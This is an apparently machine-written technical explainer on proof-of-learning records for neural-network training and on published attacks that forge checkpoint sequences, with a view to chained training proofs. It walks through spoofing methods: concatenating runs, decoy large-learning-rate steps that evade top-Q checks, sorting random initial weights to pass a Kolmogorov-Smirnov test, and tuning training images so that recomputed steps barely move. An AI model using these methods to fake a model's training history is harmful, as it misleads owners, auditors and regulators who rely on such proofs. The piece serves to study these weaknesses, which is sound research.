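# Forged checkpoint sequences in proof-of-learning and what they teach about chained training proofs

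## What is a proof-of-learning, and what is a chain of training proofs?

A proof-of-learning is a record of a machine-learning model's training, detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of the training and check whether the results match. The prover claims to have trained the model, and the verifier checks that claim. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scheme because the owner of a released model had no way to prove that its parameters came from a training run. The record consists mainly of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in the run.

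Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, soon forged records that passed the scheme's check and took less computation than training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found forgeries that took even less computation and worked under more settings of the check. These results matter for the newer idea of documenting a model's whole history as a chain of proofs, one for each stage of its training. Whether the old weaknesses carry over to such a chain depends on details of the 2021 record and its check, which in turn depend on how training works.

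### How training changes a model

A neural network is a mathematical function containing a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time. At each step the computer takes a small sample of the training data, called a batch, runs the model on it and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's answers are from the right ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The step ends with a small move against the gradient:

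new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. Training is slow if it is too small, and the weights overshoot and the run becomes unstable if it is too large. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, where "stochastic" refers to the random assignment of examples to batches. Language models are mostly trained with variants that also keep a running summary of recent gradients, called the optimizer state. To resume such a run, a checkpoint must contain the optimizer state as well as the weights.

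The main experiment by Jia and colleagues serves as an example throughout. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights (tiny by current standards), on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With 128 images per batch, an epoch took 390 steps, and the full run of 200 epochs took 78,000 steps.

### Why two identical runs end differently

Two training runs with the same starting weights, the same batches in the same order and the same learning rate often produce different models on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for nearly all large training runs. The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit number format. Adding 65504 and −65504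 first, then 1, gives 1. Adding −65504 and 1 first should give −65503, but the format cannot represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65504, and adding 65504 then gives 0.

A GPU splits its sums among many small processors. In the fast default mode, each processor adds its share to the total when it finishes, so the order of addition changes from run to run. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this for the attention layers of language models. According to the documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026), PyTorch, a widely used training library, may also time several algorithms for the same operation and pick the fastest, and the choice can differ between two runs on one machine. The result can also depend on the GPU model. When Badash and colleagues ran the same four-term product on two NVIDIA GPUs, the A100 gave 0.0020, which is correct, and the L40S gave 0.

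These differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each training step builds on the last. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), 1,000 training runs of a small network on identical inputs produced 1,000 different sets of weights after ten epochs, and a single operation caused all the variation. The losses were similar, so the models were about equally good even though their weights differed. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that flipping even one bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

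Developers can force a fixed order of addition, and Qiang and colleagues report that this is increasingly standard practice in industry. In one widely used attention implementation, the fixed order slows the gradient computation by up to 37.9%. It also only partly solves the verifier's problem, since the verifier may have different GPUs from the prover.

### What the record contains

Jia and colleagues write the record as four lists, (W, I, H, A):

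- W holds the checkpoints.
- I holds the indices of the data points that went into each batch.
- H holds a signature of those data points, a short value computed from the data, so that the prover cannot quietly swap the data later.
- A holds auxiliary information such as the model architecture, the optimizer, the loss function and the learning rates.

Making the record requires no change to the training. At every step, the prover records the batch indices, the data signature and the current settings. The prover also saves the weights every k steps, where k is the checkpoint interval, and W contains an empty placeholder for each step in between. After the run, the prover encrypts the record with the verifier's public key, so that nobody else can read or copy it, and signs the result with its own private key. The prover then has the record or its signature timestamped, or publishes it in a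 public ledger. The timestamp prevents someone who comes later from claiming to have published the record first.

In what Jia and colleagues call lazy verification, the prover keeps the training data private, publishes only the data signatures, and hands over the data points if a dispute arises. Without the signatures, a dishonest prover could publish invented checkpoints and then look for data that appears to justify them.

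Proof-of-learning has two intended uses. The first is resolving disputes over who owns a model. The true owner can show a court or another arbiter the model's training history, which a thief who copied the final weights doesn't have. The second is checking outsourced training, where a model's owner pays others to run some of the training steps on their machines and wants to know that they did. Here the worker is the prover and the owner is the verifier.

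For outsourced work, a proof only has to show that the logged steps are real. An ownership claim also requires precedence, meaning that the prover's record existed before anyone could have copied the final model. Fang and colleagues later analyzed the two requirements separately and found that each rests on unproven assumptions.

### How the verifier checks it

The verifier starts with the first checkpoint, which should contain random starting weights. The prover must draw these weights from a distribution on a public list, such as a normal distribution whose spread depends on the width of the layer. For each layer, the verifier runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the spread of the observed values with the claimed distribution and yields a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the claim is true. If any layer's p-value is too low, the verifier rejects the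 whole record.

The test is meant to stop a prover from taking someone else's trained weights, training them for a few more steps and claiming that the starting weights were random. It is quite sensitive. With a threshold of 0.01, the ResNet-20 weights failed after seven training steps on average, when the model classified 10.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. A larger network, ResNet-50 on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, failed after a single step. However, the test checks only the overall distribution of values in a layer, so rearranging those values doesn't affect the result. A prover who openly starts from trained weights skips the test and must instead supply a valid record for those weights.

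Next the verifier decides what to recompute. For each epoch, it measures the distance between every two neighbouring checkpoints, typically the ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance with one coordinate per weight. It then selects the Q largest changes. This method, called top-Q checking, is based on the reasoning that honest training tends to move in small steps, since large ones overshoot, while joining two unrelated runs would leave a conspicuous jump between them.

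For each selected change the verifier checks the data against the logged signatures, loads the earlier checkpoint and carries out the k training steps with the logged batches and settings. Call the result W' and the next logged checkpoint W. The distance between them, d(W', W), is the reproduction error. The verifier accepts the change if

d(W', W) ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance, fixed beforehand. A single change above the tolerance makes the whole record fail.

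For a training run of E epochs with S steps each, the prover stores E·S/k checkpoints and the verifier recomputes E·Q·k steps, or Q·k/S of the original training. The table applies these formulas to the ResNet-20 run, assuming four bytes per weight and the minimum check, Q = 1.

| Checkpoint interval k | Checkpoints stored | Storage | Share of training recomputed (Q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.3% |
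| 10 | 7,800 | 8.4 GB | 2.6% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% |
| 390 (one epoch) | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% |

On the last row, Jia and colleagues point out that many developers save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, so a record with k = S takes no additional storage for them. But each epoch then contains just one change to check, and a verifier who checks it in every epoch has repeated the entire training run. Verifying with little compute therefore requires a small k and a lot of disk space. For a model with a billion weights, a single checkpoint at four bytes per weight takes 4 GB even without optimizer state. Saving the weights at two bytes each halves that.

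Even light checking can reveal much of the dataset to the verifier. Jia and colleagues estimate the expected share revealed as 1 − (1 − Q·k/S)^E. In the example with Q = 1, this is about 40% at k = 1 and more than 99% at k = 10, because the verifier inspects a different slice of each of the 200 epochs. They list the disclosure of private data among the scheme's limitations.

### Why there has to be a tolerance

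The tolerance has to be larger than any reproduction error that honest training produces, or honest provers will fail. It also has to stay below the reference distance d_ref. This is the typical distance between the final weights of two models that share an architecture and a dataset but come from independent training runs, with different random starts and different batches. Two such models are unrelated for the purpose of an ownership claim, and a tolerance as large as the distance between them would let one pass for the other. Hence the rule:

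max error < δ < d_ref

Jia and colleagues normalise reproduction errors by dividing them by a reference distance, which is the distance between two independently trained models. For ResNet-20, the ℓ2 reference distance was about 71.4. A normalised error of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means the difference is as large as that between two independently trained models.

They then measured how well a run can be reproduced with the same initial weights, batches and settings. The normalised ℓ2 error was about 0.001 when they recomputed one step at a time, but 0.955 when they recomputed all 78,000 steps from the start. A verifier who faithfully repeats the entire run therefore ends up almost as far from the prover's model as an unrelated model would be. PyTorch's deterministic settings reduced the whole-run error to 0.569, but they also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage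 point. They did not reduce the error for ResNet-50, probably because they did not cover the main source of randomness in that network.

Comparing final models therefore doesn't work, because a tolerance between 0.955 and 1 would accept nearly anything. Checking short segments avoids this problem because each recomputation restarts from the prover's own logged checkpoint, so the error has only k steps to grow. Even with one checkpoint per epoch, the error stayed well below 1 and below the error for the deterministic whole run.

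Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. If the hardware adds fresh independent noise at every step, the entropy of the process, a measure of how many different paths it could take, grows linearly with the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows roughly exponentially. This is right, but the number of paths does not determine how far apart they end. The evidence for that distance comes from the measurement, which covers two small image classifiers.

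The right value for the tolerance δ depends on the hardware, architecture, dataset, checkpoint interval and training settings. One rule of thumb in the 2021 paper is to use the average size of a few training updates. Fang and colleagues object that nobody has a precise model of the noise, and that without one a verifier cannot choose the δ that best separates honest steps from false ones. Whatever value is chosen, a checkpoint can be wrong by less than δ and still pass.

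That margin may narrow, because Badash and colleagues can now reproduce GPU matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor if they know which GPU model did the original work. Current replay systems still allow for some error. *OVIG* (2026), which reruns intervals between checkpoints, allows for small differences between an honest provider and an honest checker. *SciCheck* (2026) measures the distance between the recomputed and logged weights at the end of a segment, relative to how far the weights moved during it. It draws segments at random after the prover has fixed the checkpoints, whereas the 2021 scheme picked those with the largest weight changes.

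### From one record to a chain

A language model is usually trained in more than one run. Suppose a company starts with random weights W0 and trains them on a large body of text. This gives a base model W1, which can continue a passage but is not much use as an assistant. The company then trains W1 on sample requests with good answers (instruction tuning) to get W2. Finally, it trains W2 on judgements about which of two answers people prefer (preference tuning) to get W3, the model that customers use.

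The stages are mathematically similar. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that base training and instruction tuning minimise the same loss, the error in predicting the next word fragment, except that instruction tuning counts the error only on the answer, not on the request. Preference tuning uses a different loss but keeps the same network architecture. Each stage takes a set of weights and some data and produces a new set of weights.

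A stage proof is a proof that one training stage turned one set of weights into another. A chain is a series of stage proofs in which each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced, here W0 → W1 → W2 → W3. With a complete chain, a customer or regulator could trace W3 back to a random start.

A stage proof could be a proof-of-learning record. The 2021 rule already implies a chain of such records, because it requires trained starting weights to have a record of their own. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds a similar chain from single updates. Each entry in its log contains a fingerprint of the weights before the update and another of the weights after it, and the "after" fingerprint of one entry has to match the "before" fingerprint of the next. A stage proof could instead be a cryptographic proof, which the verifier can check without redoing any of the training.

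A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing it. The company feeds W1 and a random number r into a public function Com and publishes the result, c1 = Com(W1; r). Nobody can work out W1 from c1, and the company cannot later open c1 to any other weights. Commitments link the proofs in a chain. If the proof for base training ends at c1 and the proof for instruction tuning starts at c1, both proofs are about the same weights, even though no outsider has seen those weights. The company can commit to each dataset in the same way.

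The statement is what a proof asserts publicly, and the witness consists of the private values that make it true. For instruction tuning, the statement might be that the company knows weights behind c1 and c2 and a dataset behind a third commitment, such that training the first weights on that dataset with the published settings gives the second. The witness is then W1, W2, the dataset and the random numbers inside the commitments. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives a statement of this form for decision-tree models, which says that the commitments open to a model and a dataset, and that the model equals the output of the training algorithm on that dataset. A stage proof must also include the starting weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof of each training step refers to a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the weights before and after the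 step, and the system folds the step proofs into a single proof for the run.

An accepted proof establishes only the exact statement it proves. For instance, Liang and colleagues prove that a committed language model reaches a certain loss on text that an auditor selects after the commitment. Their proof shows how well the model performs, but not how its weights were produced.

Completeness means that if the statement is true and an honest prover has a valid witness, the verifier accepts. Soundness means that a prover with realistic computing power has only a small, stated probability of getting the verifier to accept a false statement, however the prover cheats. Proofs of training usually aim for a stronger property, knowledge soundness, under which a prover who passes must possess the witness. Many are also zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns nothing about the weights or the data except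 that the statement is true.

By these definitions, the 2021 scheme looks rather different from a cryptographic proof. Its completeness depends on a well-chosen δ, since an honest prover with unusually noisy hardware can fail. Cryptographic training proofs typically need no tolerance because they replace floating-point numbers with whole-number arithmetic, in which every step has exactly one correct result. Liu and Sharma's scheme is somewhere in between. It replays only a random share of the updates, but they prove that honest logs always pass and give an upper bound on the probability that a log with a given number of false updates passes.

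Jia and colleagues had no such bound for soundness. Instead, they required that forging a record take, on average, at least as many resources as training the model. They called a record a dishonest spoof if it passes verification although its maker used fewer resources than honest training requires.

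## Why was forging a checkpoint sequence expected to cost as much as training?

Suppose a company has trained ResNet-20 and a rival has stolen the final weights, W_T. The rival wants to forge a record that ends in those weights and passes the verifier's check. Jia and colleagues argued that this would take at least as much work as the original training. They supported this with a theorem about noise, a set of experiments and a conjecture, which together cover the forging strategies they had thought of.

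### What the forger knows and what counts as success

In the 2021 threat model, the forger knows the final weights, the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer and the other training settings, and has the full training dataset and may modify it. The forger does not know the random elements of the original run: the starting weights, the order of the batches, the random number seeds and the hardware noise. Zhang and colleagues call the permission to modify the dataset essential to their forgeries, which use slightly altered training images.

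With C_T for the cost of the owner's training and C_A for the cost of a forgery, both including storage, the security condition is:

E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A]

A thief can still get a record by retraining the model from scratch. Jia and colleagues call this an honest spoof and don't mind it, since the thief has gained nothing from the theft.

The owner may have trained inefficiently. If someone finds a faster way to reach the same weights, a forger can use it and do less computation than the owner did. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) handles this by assuming that no procedure reaches the target weights with less computation than the owner's, unless it uses those weights. One reason it gives is that owners usually pick the best training algorithms available.

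The cost condition is supposed to hold for four kinds of spoof:

- A retraining-based spoof is an exact copy of the owner's record.
- A stochastic spoof is a different record that ends in the same weights and in which every step is valid.
- A structurally correct spoof contains steps that training could not have produced, but passes the check anyway.
- A distillation-based spoof is a valid record for a modified model that performs as well as the stolen one.

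A forgery can be hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as stochastic because the record differs from the owner's and still passes verification. Fang and colleagues classify the same forgeries as structurally correct. The classification matters for the defence because a stricter check might catch an invalid step, but checking steps individually can't catch a record whose steps are all valid.

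Proof-of-learning does not fully cover distillation. Jia and colleagues concede that a proof cannot connect a model to a surrogate, which is a second model trained to imitate the first.

### Why an exact copy is out of reach

The theorem about noise concerns retraining-based spoofs and is the entropy argument already described. If the hardware noise z is independent from step to step and always follows the same distribution, each step adds entropy H(z), so T steps add T × H(z).

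Even a little noise at each step makes it practically impossible to reproduce a training run exactly. If the noise led to just two equally likely outcomes at each of the ResNet-20 run's 78,000 steps, a forger who repeated the run would have one chance in 2^78,000 of retracing the owner's path.

Fang and colleagues consider the assumption about the noise oversimplified, but the conclusion hardly depends on its details. The bigger limitation is that a forger doesn't need the owner's path, because the verifier accepts any path that passes its checks. The noise also helps the forger, since it is the reason the verifier has to tolerate any error.

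### Running the training backwards

A forger who knows the last checkpoint could try to work out the one before it, then the one before that, until reaching something that looks like a random start. Ignoring noise, this means solving the training equation for the earlier weights:

W_{t−1} − W_t − η × gradient(W_{t−1}) = 0

The forger has to solve for W_{t−1}, but the equation includes the gradient at W_{t−1}. No formula for the solution is known for deep networks, so the forger must use a root-finding method, which involves guessing W_{t−1}, computing how far the left side is from zero, and improving the guess. Each evaluation requires a gradient, and computing the gradient is most of the work in a training step. Even a forger whose first guess was right would have to compute one gradient to confirm it. Jia and colleagues conclude that undoing a step takes at least as much computation as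 doing it.

In their experiments, they compared three root-finding methods on a tiny model and chose the one that converged fastest. Inversion with that method still took at least ten times as many gradient evaluations as training.

The forger could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps. To test this, Jia and colleagues inverted 50 steps of LeNet5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, at various learning rates and repeated each experiment 35 times. At learning rates above 0.0001, the reproduction error rose quickly after a few steps.

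They also inverted 50 steps on their two larger networks. For ResNet-20, the normalised ℓ2 error was 0.048, compared with about 0.001 for honest single steps. For ResNet-50, the error was 0.016.

The starting weights were a separate obstacle to forgery. Jia and colleagues trained each network for 50 steps, inverted all 50, and ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the resulting weights. For ResNet-20, the average p-value was 0.044, above the 0.01 threshold they had used elsewhere, but the lowest was about 10^−28, and a record fails if even one layer fails. For ResNet-50, even the average was below 10^−12.

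The strength of the reproduction errors as evidence depends on the tolerance, δ. For single steps of ResNet-20, the 2021 rule allows any normalised δ between roughly 0.001 and 1, and a verifier who chose 0.1 would have accepted the inverted steps. The failed test of the starting weights is stronger evidence, but only against a forger who uses whatever starting weights the inversion produces. A forger who first chooses suitable starting weights and then fills in the checkpoints between them and the final weights would not fail that test.

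The argument that forgery takes as much computation as training also has a gap, because it assumes that the forger has to solve the equation, or at least check a solution. If the forger can make a step land within the tolerance whatever the gradient is, they don't need to compute the gradient. Fang and colleagues later forged records this way.

Jia and colleagues conjectured that inverting a training sequence with numerical root-finding will always take at least as much computation as training the same model (Conjecture 1), but wrote that they knew of no way to prove this formally. The conjecture is much narrower than the cost condition, which covers every forging strategy. Yet they wrote in the abstract that their analyses and experiments show a forger must do at least as much work as gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that no proof supported that claim.

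### Joining two honest runs

The other family of strategies builds the record forwards, using the stolen weights as a shortcut. The simplest is to train the stolen model a little further, which gives a genuine record from W_T to a slightly different model. But this record starts from trained weights, so the verifier will either reject the claim that they are a random initialization or ask for a record of how they were trained.

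The thief can cover this up by concatenation:

1. Train a new model of the same architecture from a random start for a small number of steps, and keep the record.
2. Train the stolen model for one more epoch, and keep that record as well.
3. Put the second record after the first and present them as a single run.

Every step in the combined record is genuine except the one that joins the two runs, where the weights jump from those of the barely trained new model to W_T.

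Jia and colleagues built such records with a checkpoint at every step and measured the jump. It was about as large as the reference distance d_ref, as expected for two unrelated models, and far larger than any honest update. Top-Q checking with Q = 1 therefore finds the jump, and it requires recomputing only 200 steps in a 200-epoch record.

Random checking would almost certainly miss the jump. A verifier who recomputes 200 randomly chosen steps has a reported 1 in 390 chance of finding it. The bound in *SciCheck* gives the same result. If a share f of the segments is fabricated, n random draws catch at least one with probability at least 1 − (1 − f)^n. For one false step in 78,000 and 200 draws, this is about 0.26%, or 1 in 390. If half the record is fabricated, the same formula gives 99.9% after ten draws. Random checks therefore work well against wholesale fabrication, but the verifier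 would have to recompute half the run to have an even chance of finding a single false step.

Jia and colleagues saw that a forger who knows Q can evade top-Q checking by taking Q genuine training steps in each epoch at a very large learning rate. These steps are valid and are the largest in the epoch, so the verifier checks only these steps and never reaches the false one. The 2021 paper suggests three remedies: a larger Q, added random checks, or periodic tests of the model's performance, which very large steps would probably damage.

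I would not expect much from the first two.

A larger Q means more computation for the verifier, and the forger can add more large steps until the verifier has to recompute the entire run. Random checks have the 1-in-390 problem. A performance test is more promising, but it only checks how well the intermediate models work, not how they were produced. Fang and colleagues later used the weakness to build a working forgery.

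Jia and colleagues also considered a forger who avoids the jump by steering the new run towards the stolen weights. The direct way is to add a loss term that penalises distance from W_T. However, the record has to include the loss function, and a loss that refers to the final weights before training has reached them reveals the forgery. Chang and colleagues are less confident that the verifier would notice. They argue that if the prover supplies the training algorithm as an executable program, the verifier may find it hard to tell what the program does internally. The 2021 scheme avoids that problem only if the verifier insists on algorithms from an approved list.

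According to an appendix to the 2021 paper, the forger could not hide the steering in the training data instead, because the distance between the current weights and W_T does not depend on the data, so its gradient with respect to the data is zero. This is true of the weights before a step, but the weights after the step depend on the batch, and Zhang and colleagues differentiated through the step to find out how to alter the images.

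### What the argument took for granted

Jia and colleagues assumed that anyone producing an ordered sequence of checkpoints could realistically work only forwards or backwards. But the verifier only checks whether each selected pair of neighbouring checkpoints fits the logged data and settings, so a forger can write all the checkpoints first and then look for data or settings that fit them. Zhang and colleagues did this within months, and Chang and colleagues later redefined "reverse direction" to mean this procedure.

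Even for this wider classification, Chang and colleagues have to assume that finding data which produces a chosen update takes more compute than calculating the update once. Their reason is that solving a problem is usually harder than checking the answer. They exempt algorithms whose output is the same for any data. A training step with a learning rate close to zero nearly fits that exemption, since it leaves the weights almost unchanged whatever the batch contains.

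Fang and colleagues, several of whom had proposed the original scheme, identified the premises that the 2021 argument depends on. The first premise, reproducibility, is that an honest step can be repeated to within a small error. For security, the tolerance δ must also be only slightly larger than the largest honest error, because a forger can exploit any gap between the two. They prove that each step has a smallest tolerance that still accepts a required share of honest results, but the verifier cannot get its value from the proof.

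Representativeness is the premise that a verifier can check only some of the updates and still catch an invalid record. It requires a proper subset of the updates that contains an invalid update whenever the full record does. Top-Q checking picks updates by size alone, and the size of one update is no evidence of whether another is valid. It did so well in the 2021 experiment because concatenation happened to put its invalid step among the largest updates.

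The remaining premise, which Fang and colleagues call cheapness, is that no algorithm given the dataset and W_T can produce a fully valid record ending in W_T with less work than honest training takes on average. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds the same premise implicit in the definition of proof-of-learning. This premise is the hardest to settle, because the loss of a deep network has many minima and nobody knows whether already having one makes it easier to find a valid path to it. Fang and colleagues tried and failed to find such a path, but they regard the question as an open problem in learning theory. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists a proof-of-learning that withstands deliberate forgery as an unsolved problem.

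## How did altered training data forge a checkpoint sequence?

Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of honest training, which computes weights from data. They first wrote down checkpoints that ended in the stolen weights, then altered training images until the verifier's recomputation of each interval landed within the tolerance δ of the next checkpoint. They posted the method in 2021 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, a year after the original scheme appeared there.

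The data signatures in the record don't prevent the forgery, because the forger alters the images before signing them. In the samples Zhang and colleagues printed, the changes are invisible to the eye.

### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong answer. To make one from an image X, an attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and looks for a pattern of noise R that minimises

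L(f(X + R), y′) + α‖R‖

Here f is the model, L is the loss, y′ is a wrong label, and α sets the penalty for large changes to the image. The attacker uses gradient descent, as in training, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

The forger also adjusts pixels, but does so to make training on the altered images move the weights in a chosen way. Zhang and colleagues took much of the idea from "deep leakage from gradients", a technique for reconstructing private training images from a gradient that a participant in joint training has shared. The technique starts with dummy images and adjusts them until they produce the shared gradient.

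Tuning images in this way requires second-order gradients. A training step uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and the forger has to calculate how that gradient would change if a pixel changed. Most modern networks allow this calculation, but it takes more computation than an ordinary gradient. Researchers later disagreed about how much more.

### Attack I: one step to the stolen weights

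The first version alters only one batch of images. The forger draws random starting weights, trains honestly for a few steps, and then tunes a batch so that one training step on it produces the stolen weights W_T. If the tuning worked, forging the record would take little more computation than the short honest run.

Zhang and colleagues found it difficult to get the tuning in Attack I to converge, so they concentrated on two later versions in their experiments. Fang and colleagues also tried Attack I and could not get it to converge.

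One obstacle is the length of the step. A barely trained ResNet-20 is a distance of about 71 from the stolen model, about as far as any unrelated model. At a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient would need a length of about 710 to cover that distance in one step. The untuned gradients that Zhang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 had a length of about 8. The forger could log a much higher learning rate, but the gradient would still have to point in the right direction across all 270,000 weights.

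Fang and colleagues explain the failure by counting dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 integers from 0 to 255, so it can produce only a tiny subset of the possible updates to the network's 270,000 weights. A batch gives the forger more numbers to adjust. The batches of ten in Zhang and colleagues' experiments contain 30,720, which is still far too few, but a batch of 88 would contain as many numbers as the network has weights. Counting dimensions therefore doesn't rule out Attack I with a large batch, although having enough numbers to adjust doesn't guarantee that the forger can reach the right update.

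Other experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that the direction of a training step is a problem even when the step is small. They took a randomly initialized model and tried a training step on each image in the dataset separately. No step brought the model closer to the stolen weights, and the same was true of a model already trained for 200 epochs. They also tried to approach W_T over a whole training run, alternating between tuning synthetic data to reduce the distance and training on that data. The training loss and the distance tended to move in opposite directions, so the researchers considered this approach unlikely to get close enough to the stolen model.

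### Attack II: steps that go almost nowhere

In Attack II, the forger places neighbouring checkpoints less than δ apart and tunes the images so that training on them hardly changes the weights. The images therefore don't have to move the weights towards a particular checkpoint. The verifier loads a checkpoint, runs the k logged steps and ends up almost where it started. The next checkpoint is less than δ away from there, so the interval passes.

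The forgery works only if the gap between the checkpoints and the drift during recomputation together fit within the tolerance δ. The forger keeps the drift small by tuning each batch until one training step on it moves the weights by less than γ, a limit far below δ. In the worst case, k such steps all move the weights in the same direction and the drift approaches kγ, so γ must be very small when k = 100.

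An easy way to make the gradient vanish is to make the loss very small. If a classifier is already almost certain of the right answer, training on that image teaches it almost nothing. The forger therefore minimises

L(f(X + R), y) + α‖R‖

which is the formula for an adversarial example with the correct label y in place of the wrong one. The altered image is thus easier for the model than the original. This is much closer to ordinary training than Attack I, since the forger only has to push a loss down and not steer its gradient towards a chosen value.

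On CIFAR-10, tuning reduced the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the average squared length of the gradient from 61.13 to 0.12, so the gradient itself became roughly 23 times shorter.

The tolerance determines how many checkpoints the forger needs. If the starting weights are as far from W_T as an unrelated model is, the normalised distance to cover is 1. With a normalised tolerance of 0.05, for example, consecutive checkpoints can be nearly 0.05 apart, so a little over 20 intervals are enough. An honest record with k = 100 has 780 intervals.

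The simplest choice is to space the checkpoints evenly on a straight line from the start to W_T. However, Jia and colleagues had suggested occasionally testing the accuracy of the intermediate models. To prepare for such tests, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the stolen weights, a lot for the early checkpoints and less for the later ones. The accuracy of the forged checkpoints then rose much as it had in the honest run.

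### Starting weights that resemble the stolen ones

Starting weights closer to W_T would need fewer intervals, but they also have to pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Since that test does not depend on the order of the values within a layer, the forger can draw a random value for each weight from the permitted distribution and then choose where to put the values. The forger puts the largest value where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where the model has its second largest, and so on.

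Suppose three stolen weights are 0.30, −0.20 and 0.05, and the random draws are −0.11, 0.02 and 0.14. In the order drawn, their ℓ2 distance from the stolen weights is 0.47. Rearranging them as 0.14, −0.11 and 0.02 reduces the distance to 0.19. This is the closest arrangement, and sorting finds it with almost no computation.

The values are random draws from the right distribution, so the test gives no grounds for rejecting them. Detecting that the weights in the first and last checkpoints have exactly the same rank order would require a different test.

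### Attack III: a hundred batches at once

In Attack II, the forger tunes the batch for every step separately. Attack III saves time by treating all k batches in an interval as one large batch and tuning them together at the earlier checkpoint. This divides the number of tuning rounds by k, though each round handles k times as many images.

The verifier still runs the batches one after another, so the weights move slightly before the second batch, a little more before the third, and so on. Each gradient then differs slightly from the one the forger computed. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error. Let α now be an upper limit on the length of the gradient, and β an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. After j steps at learning rate η, the weights have moved by at most jηα, so the next gradient has changed by at most jηαβ. Adding up the effects over the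 interval gives

distance to the next checkpoint ≤ η²αβ(k−1)(k−2)/2 + γ − σ

The term γ − σ is the distance at which the forger stops tuning, where σ is a safety margin. If σ is larger than the first term, the verifier's result is within γ of the next checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues measured α at about 0.03 and β at about 0.025. With k = 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, these values make the first term about 0.036. For ResNet-20, even a normalised tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of about 0.7, which is much larger. However, the measured values are averages and the bound requires maximums, so the calculation only makes success plausible. The evidence for success comes from the experiments.

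### Where the forgeries worked and what they cost

For Attack II, Zhang and colleagues put the cost of a forged step at 31 gradient computations. This matches ten rounds of tuning at three gradient computations each, plus one for the update itself. An honest step takes one, and the honest run had 78,000 steps. The forger therefore breaks even at

78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516 steps

Every forged step takes more computation than an honest one, so forging reduces the total only by using fewer steps. The limit also depends heavily on the number of tuning rounds, and different passages and versions of the paper give one, ten and twenty rounds for reducing the gradient to 0.12. With twenty rounds, the same calculation would give a limit of about 1,280 steps.

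In the experiments, a forgery counted as successful if it had smaller reproduction errors than an honest record under four distance measures and took less time and storage to make. This is a demanding standard for the errors, because the forged record must pass at any single tolerance at which the honest record passes. The honest records came from the same networks and 200-epoch runs as in the 2021 paper, with k = 100.

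The table shows the ranges Zhang and colleagues found. They describe the figures as numbers of steps, but the method requires the number of steps to be divisible by k. With k = 100, the figures only make sense as numbers of checkpoint intervals.

| Forgery | Dataset | Intervals needed to pass | Intervals at which forging took as long as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack II | CIFAR-10 | 15 | 30 |
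| Attack II | CIFAR-100 | 40 | 50 |
| Attack III | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 300 |
| Attack III | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 300 |

On this reading, Attack II broke even at about 3,000 steps on CIFAR-10, close to the calculated limit. Its margin on CIFAR-100 was small, since the forger needed at least 40 intervals and could use at most 50. Attack III had a much larger margin, but it has to hold all k batches in memory at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore had to reduce the batch size from ten images to two for the larger network used with CIFAR-100.

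The forged records are oddly short. Three thousand steps of ten images each use 30,000 images, less than one pass through CIFAR-10, whereas the honest run made 200 passes. A person reading the record would probably wonder how so little training produced a good model, but the 2021 check doesn't test whether that is plausible.

Zhang and colleagues also found step counts that worked on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. In further tests, the forger had training data that did not overlap with the owner's. Attacks II and III do not require the owner's images, because any batch works if tuning can make its gradient small enough. Zhang and colleagues note that a forger could even present an entirely different dataset as the one used to train W_T.

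The forging was also timed on GPUs less powerful than the Tesla V100 that produced the honest record, down to a Tesla T4. Fewer forged steps fit into the owner's training time on weaker hardware, but the forger still needs the same number, because that number depends on the distances between the weights.

### The dispute over whether the attacks work

Fang and colleagues agreed that proof-of-learning was insecure but thought these attacks were poor evidence of that. They objected that Attack II works only if the forger can choose a large checkpoint interval and, with it, a large tolerance. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used k = 100 and δ = 0.1, which lets a recomputed checkpoint be off by a tenth of the distance between unrelated models. When Fang and colleagues divided both values by ten, the tuning no longer converged. One reason they give is that software adds small constants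 in some layers to keep the arithmetic stable, so the loss and its gradient don't quite reach zero even when the prediction is perfect.

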